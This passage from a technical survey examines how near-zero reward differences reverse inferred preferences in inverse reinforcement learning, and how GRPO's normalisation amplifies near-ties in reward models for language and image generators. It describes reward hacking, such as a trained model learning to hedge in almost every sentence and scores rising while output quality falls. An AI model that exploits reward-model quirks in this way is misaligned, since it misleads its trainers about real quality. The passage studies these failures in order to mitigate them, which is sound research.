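| 1% | 0.025 | 0.506 | about 24,000 |

Making δ five times smaller requires 25 times as much data. The observer can choose how much risk to accept, but only by assuming the distribution is normal near zero, where there is usually the least evidence about its shape.

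Someone willing to specify a whole distribution doesn't need a cut-off, because Bayes' rule combines the distribution with the data to give a probability for every possible reward. With the same normal distribution and a count of 53 to 47 for the second action, the probability that the agent really prefers the first is about 28%, which describes the evidence much better than odds of 400 to 1 against.

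However, a distribution over rewards makes some sizes more plausible than others, so it acts as a soft size limit and the value of β matters again. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require the user to specify β. It simulated gridworld demonstrators with four values of β, from random to optimal, and trained its method on each demonstrator using each of the four values. The effect of a wrong β on the learned action probabilities depended on the size of the error and the amount of data. The paper proposes inferring β too, which would again need some fixed scale for the rewards.

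Bayes' rule doesn't correct for errors that the model leaves out, such as a habit of pressing the right-hand button. The model has to include the possibility of such a habit and an estimate of how large it might be.

### Leaving the question open

Observers can also report that the data do not determine the sign. In the two-action case, they name a preferred action only if the 95% confidence interval for its frequency excludes 50%. The table compares this rule with the minimum difference of 1, for 100 choices. The forced answer is the action chosen more often, and ties count as neither right nor wrong.

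| True probability of first action | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | Minimum difference of 1 | 50% | 42% | 8% (ties) |
| 0.505 | Answer only if the interval excludes 50% | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| 0.731 | Answer only if the interval excludes 50% | 99.9% | almost never | 0.1% |

The cautious rule has almost no downside when the agent has a clear preference, and the observer doesn't need to know in advance whether the agent has one.

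The same idea works with more actions. (This is a derivation from the definitions.) Let v be the agent's true log-probabilities after subtracting their average. With one state, v equals β · c(R), so its direction is all that the STARC distance needs. Let v̂ be the estimate of v, with an error of length at most e. If e is smaller than the length of v̂, the angle between the two is at most arcsin(e/‖v̂‖), and therefore

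STARC error ≤ sin(½ arcsin(e/‖v̂‖)),

which is about half of e/‖v̂‖ when e is small. If e is at least as large as ‖v̂‖, the true vector could point in any direction, and the observer should give no answer.

Suppose an agent makes 200 choices among three actions and takes them 133, 49 and 18 times. The length of v̂ is 1.41, and the usual large-sample approximation gives e = 0.50 at 95% confidence. The STARC error is then at most 0.18. The observer doesn't need values for m, M or β to get this guarantee, because they measure how far the agent is from indifference instead of assuming it.

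To allow for a flawed model, the observer adds the largest plausible effect of the flaw to e. For the agent observed at 49.5%, a habit that changes the rate by one percentage point can shift the log-odds by 0.04. The observed log-odds are only −0.02, so the sign remains uncertain even after a million observations.

Methods for larger problems produce confidence sets that could play the same role. When the data do not determine the weights uniquely, Virk and colleagues keep every pair of θ and τ that nearly satisfies their equations. The mismatch they allow depends on an assumed maximum for the temperature τ. Because they fix the length of θ, this maximum sets a minimum for the product of β and reward, much like m.

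One important difference is that a cautious assumption about the maximum τ leads to a vaguer answer, which is a warning that an observer who forces a single answer doesn't get. Suppose there is one agent with two actions, the difference in reward is either +1 or −1, and the second action again wins by 53 to 47. If the assumed maximum for τ is 1, the confidence set contains only −1. The true agent has a τ of 50, and with a maximum that allows for this, the set contains both +1 and −1.

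The confidence sets of Villin and colleagues are ellipsoids around the estimated weights, and they need only an upper limit on the size of the reward. They are wide in directions where the behaviour has revealed little, and they are valid only after the observer has collected enough information in every direction that the available environments can reveal. An ellipsoid that contains the zero reward also contains opposite preferences, so the sign is unsettled.

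When an agent looks indifferent because its actions barely matter, the observer may be able to change the environment to test whether the indifference is genuine. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates the task. The learner first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add most to what it knows. In their experiments, this required up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives for an equally transferable reward. In one set of very diverse environments, cycling through all of them for 100 rounds gave a worst-case loss about three times as large as choosing actively from the start.

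## What experiments and trained reward models show

The theorems show that a tiny error in a policy can reverse an inferred preference, but not how often this happens. Experiments with imperfect demonstrators provide some evidence about the frequency. So do reward models trained on human preferences, because near-ties are common in them and some training methods magnify those near-ties.

### Demonstrators who differ from the assumed model

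Hong and colleagues tested whether a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator leads to a slightly wrong reward. In their simplest task, a simulated demonstrator crosses an 8 × 4 grid towards a goal worth 3. It can get trapped in lava squares, for a reward of 0, or at a waypoint, for a reward of 1. The observer knows everything except the value of the goal and assumes that the demonstrator is noisily optimal, but the demonstrator actually underestimates its chance of slipping or discounts the future too steeply.

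As the bias grew, the error in the inferred value also grew, but less than proportionally to the KL divergence between the real and assumed policies. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the observer infers where the pilot is trying to land. For a test with real people, Hong and colleagues collected landings by ten players, who often misjudged gravity and crashed too early. They trained a policy to imitate the players and gave the observer a series of models between a near-optimal pilot and this imitation. The observer inferred the landing site more accurately when its model was closer to the imitation.

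These experiments measure average error, and none of the demonstrators is close to indifferent. In the grid, the observer considers 64 values for the goal, all between 1 and 4. Every candidate therefore ranks the goal at least as high as the waypoint, and both above lava, so no two candidates have opposite preferences. In Lunar Lander, the pilot earns a large reward for landing and a penalty for crashing, wherever the pad is. Both candidate sets therefore have a built-in lower limit on ‖c(R)‖. The theory predicts the good results for such sets, but we can't infer from them what would happen without the limit.

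The earlier study *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) covered eight kinds of departure from optimal behaviour, including random noise, optimism and short-sightedness. It used simulated demonstrators because nobody knows real people's reward functions well enough to check the answers. The observer used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 reward functions in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. The score was the log loss, which is low when the observer assigns a high probability to the true reward function.

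An observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rationality could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour. Knowing the right kind of bias, but not its strength, was often enough to do much better. Biased demonstrators could be more informative than optimal ones if the observer modelled them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing. For a driver who planned three steps ahead, the log loss was 0.690.

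Log loss does not distinguish a reversed preference from a reward of slightly the wrong size. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with one state and two actions, a Boltzmann-rational agent reveals its reward function completely while an optimal agent reveals nothing. If the optimal agent behaves the same way under every candidate reward function, all the candidates favour the same action (ties aside), so the extra information from the Boltzmann-rational agent concerns only the size of the reward.

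Skalse and Abate cite this study as evidence that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors and that better models reduce them. They also mention work by Freedman and colleagues, in which the observer's mistakes about which options the demonstrator had sometimes lead to catastrophic results. Neither study isolates the effect of near-indifference.

More recent work relaxes other assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier studies of human models assume a fixed policy, and instead infers the reward of a person who is still learning. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the task. They assume that a reward function close to the true one explains the behaviour, and find that with enough data the inferred reward transfers to new environments as well as the demonstrator does. But they again measure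 closeness as an absolute distance, so where the true reward is near zero, the reward that explains the behaviour can have the opposite sign.

### Rare reversals and small average errors

The encouraging experiments and the discouraging theorem can both be right, because Hong and colleagues gradually increase a natural bias, while the theorem allows for the worst combination of bias and reward function. A calculation with one state and two actions shows how far apart the two results can be.

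Suppose β = 1, differences in reward follow the earlier normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and every agent has a habit that lowers the frequency of its first action by one percentage point. The habit reverses the inferred preference only if the agent would otherwise take the first action between 50% and 51% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in reward between 0 and 0.04. About 0.8% of agents are in this range, so the average STARC error is 0.008, although the worst is 1. An experiment with 20 randomly chosen agents has an 85% chance of including none of these agents.

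No published experiment seems to vary a minimum norm, either on the raw reward or on c(R), and measure the effect on the inferred preferences. Hong and colleagues' grid would be a convenient place to run one. The experimenter could multiply all the rewards by 0.1 and then by 0.01, add the negative of every candidate to the candidate set, and keep the policy error the same size throughout.

### Which normalisation best predicts regret

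The experiment in which Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.856 between a STARC distance and regret also gives more evidence about removing the trivial part first and then fixing the size. It compared 223 measures, some of which leave out a step, so we can see what each step contributes. The table gives the correlations with regret when both the scaling and the final distance use ordinary Euclidean length.

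| | Not scaled | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.304 | 0.618 |
| Shaping and redistribution removed | 0.146 | 0.856 |

Removing the trivial part helps only when the rewards are also scaled. One likely reason is that Skalse and colleagues multiplied most of their random rewards by a number between 0 and 10. Without scaling, these multipliers affect the distance but not the regret.

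The choice of length also matters. With the sum of absolute values instead of Euclidean length, the correlation rose from 0.856 to 0.873. The best measure, at 0.876, removed only shaping and weighted each transition by its probability in the final distance. Skalse and colleagues suggest that such weighting has much the same effect as removing redistribution, since it ignores impossible transitions and gives little weight to unlikely ones. The reverse, weighting the scaling step but not the final distance, gave a correlation of −0.035. Rewards for impossible transitions then don't affect the scaling but still count towards the distance.

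The experiment did not include c(R), which took too much computation. It measured only average regret for known reward functions and involved no inference from behaviour, so it did not test the near-zero hazard. But a proof in the same paper involves the hazard directly. It uses the construction from the theorem about rewards of fixed raw length, with redistribution in place of shaping, to show that two rewards with opposite preferences can be arbitrarily close under EPIC.

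### How training methods rescale learned rewards

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train the language model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, which assumes that people choose according to the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and the scores as rewards. As before, the choices don't determine the constant added to the scores, and here that constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

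GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, removes the constant and then fixes the scale. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of responses and the reward model scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but does not divide. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division, not the subtraction, as the step that changes the training objective.

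It follows from the definitions that GRPO in effect repeats the first two steps of the STARC distance. If we treat the G responses as the actions in a one-state problem, the centred scores are the canonical part c(r). Their standard deviation is ‖c(r)‖/√(G − 1), so the advantages are c(r) scaled to length √(G − 1). The table shows the result for two responses.

| Scores | Scores minus their average | GRPO advantages |
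|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 1, −1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| 1.01, 0.99 | 0.01, −0.01 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.99, 1.01 | −0.01, 0.01 | −0.71, 0.71 |

A near-tie affects the language model as much as a clear preference does, although an exact tie has no effect. Changing each score by 0.02 turns the second row into the fourth and reverses the update. Dr. GRPO's update would also have the wrong sign, but it would be a hundred times smaller than for the first row.

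Exact ties are common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during the training of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. These ties waste data but don't push the model in the wrong direction.

Responses with nearly equal rewards need finer-grained scores. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses recommender systems whose rewards come from a limited sample of people. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same reward and the eighth is higher by the smallest possible step. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, the same as if the eighth were the only correct answer. If the gap is no larger than the sampling error, the sign of the advantage depends on which people were sampled. A share near one half, estimated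 from 25 people, has a standard error of 0.1. If two responses have independent errors of this size and their true scores differ by 0.02, the estimates put them in the wrong order about 44% of the time. GRPO then reinforces the worse response at full strength.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* compares this with dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. A group whose scores vary a hundred times less than the batch then gets advantages a hundred times smaller. Some implementations add a constant to the group's standard deviation, which gives milder protection against near-ties. A constant equal to the standard deviation halves the advantages, and with a much larger one the near-tie has almost no effect. A constant chosen only to avoid division by zero is usually too small to help.

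*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the mean squared error of GRPO's update for a prompt. The bound is proportional to the noise divided by the variance of the rewards for that prompt, so if the noise stays the same, dividing the variance by 100 multiplies the bound by 100.

### Measurements with and without the division

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without it. The rewards came from a model trained on comparisons, which gives fine-grained but noisy scores. The paper used three versions of the reward, one for quality alone and two that also favoured varied responses.

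| Reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval, with division | Without | Win rate in creative writing, with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality and unusual phrases | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality and varied meanings | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Dropping the division by the standard deviation improved five of the six results. The creative-writing scores are uncertain by about three or four points either way, so the small decline in the last row means little. On mathematics problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards, the division made almost no difference. This agrees with a calculation in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. With eight responses and 0-or-1 rewards, the standard deviation of a group whose rewards are not all equal always lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it can't inflate one group much more than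 another.

The comparison supports the view that GRPO amplifies noise, but it includes no count of reversed signs and no separate test of near-ties. Dropping the division also changes how much each prompt contributes to training, which may explain part of the improvement.

Image generators have the same problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *Pref-GRPO* that reward models give similar images almost identical scores, and that GRPO then turns the small differences between those scores into large advantages. They call this an "illusory advantage". During training, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another.

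Wang and colleagues address this by comparing every pair of images in a group and using each image's win rate as its reward. They report a 5.84% improvement on their own 600-prompt benchmark. Win rates help if, as they argue, comparisons are more reliable than scores when images are close in quality. But win rates also discard how much better one image is than another. If eight images are equally good and the comparison model always slightly favours the darker one, the win rates run from 0 to 1, and training still makes the images darker.

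*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines a different consequence of the division. In its experiments, language-model agents received a small extra reward at each step for making predictions. When this bonus is the only thing that varies within a group, the division cancels its size, so a smaller bonus does no less harm. Over a tenfold range of bonuses, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and training collapsed every time. Both this loss of scale and reversed preferences arise from scaling a tiny signal up to a fixed length.

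### Different scores for equally good answers

Sometimes two different responses deserve the same reward. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 scored the answer Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3. It scored Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3, lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

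Viswanathan and colleagues tested four popular reward models on prompts with several equally good answers, counting two scores as equal if they differed by less than 10% of the spread for that prompt. The models ranked good answers above bad ones 93% to 99% of the time, but gave equally good answers equal scores only 35% to 45% of the time.

Preferring one of two equally good answers is harmless unless the reward model always breaks ties in the same way, which the language model can learn to exploit. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons between answers. 80% of the comparisons concerned correctness. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on this reward model's scores learned to hedge in almost every sentence and became worse at following instructions.

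Their solution turns near-ties into exact ties. They run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off, to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then group responses whose scores probably differ by less than a threshold and replace each score with the rank of its group. In the hedging experiment, this preserved the model's ability to follow instructions.

It also makes the reward model less able to tell answers apart. The share of equal answers that GRM treated as equal rose from 41% to 79%, but the share of unequal answers it ranked correctly fell from 97% to 83%. For Skywork V1, the first share rose from 42% to 53% and the second fell from 99% to 97%.

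Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models, and made 24 comparisons between grouped and ungrouped scores. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 and, by their count, significantly worse in none. That count favours grouping because it leaves out a large fall with the newer Skywork V2. In one setting, the average result on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs with grouping failed. The failure also raised the standard deviation to 28.3, so the fall did not count as significant.

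Grouping lets the observer report no preference, like the earlier rule based on confidence intervals and unlike a lower limit on ‖c(R)‖. But it needs a threshold in the reward model's own units, which vary widely between models. Viswanathan and colleagues used 13 handwritten prompts to choose thresholds of 10 for both Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. GRPO also still divides by the standard deviation after grouping, so responses in different groups get advantages as large as before.

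### How small a change reverses a score

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the near-zero hazard comes from Ono and colleagues. They ask how much a reward model would have to change before training reinforced a response that it now suppresses, or the reverse. The last layer of a typical reward model computes a weighted sum w · h, where h is a list of features of the response. With Dr. GRPO, the advantage of response j is therefore

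Aⱼ = w · (hⱼ − h̄),

where h̄ is the average of the features over the group. Changing w by a vector of length t changes Aⱼ by at most t · ‖hⱼ − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

The tolerable change in w shrinks in proportion to the advantage, just as the tolerable change in the reward shrinks with ‖c(R)‖ for demonstrators. If hⱼ is at distance 2 from the average, an advantage of 1 survives any change in w shorter than 0.5, but an advantage of 0.02 survives only changes shorter than 0.01.

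Ono and colleagues use Δⱼ to make training more cautious. They choose a length ε and multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, which gives the advantage's worst value under any change in w of length up to ε. In experiments on summarising posts and following instructions, this method had a higher win rate than Dr. GRPO and three other methods in most settings. A separate reward model stood in for human judges.

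The results support Ono and colleagues' assumption that reversed signs are a frequent cause of reward hacking, where scores rise but response quality does not. They don't isolate the effect of near-ties, because the method changes the weight of every response. Near-ties also remain a problem for the method, because Ono and colleagues allow the multiplier to become negative. With ε = 0.1 and a feature distance of 2, the formula turns an advantage of 0.02 into −0.18 and one of −0.02 into 0.18. A tiny change in the reward model can therefore still reverse a sizeable update. Setting negative multipliers to zero would avoid this, because a response would then contribute nothing to the update when the sign of its advantage is in doubt.
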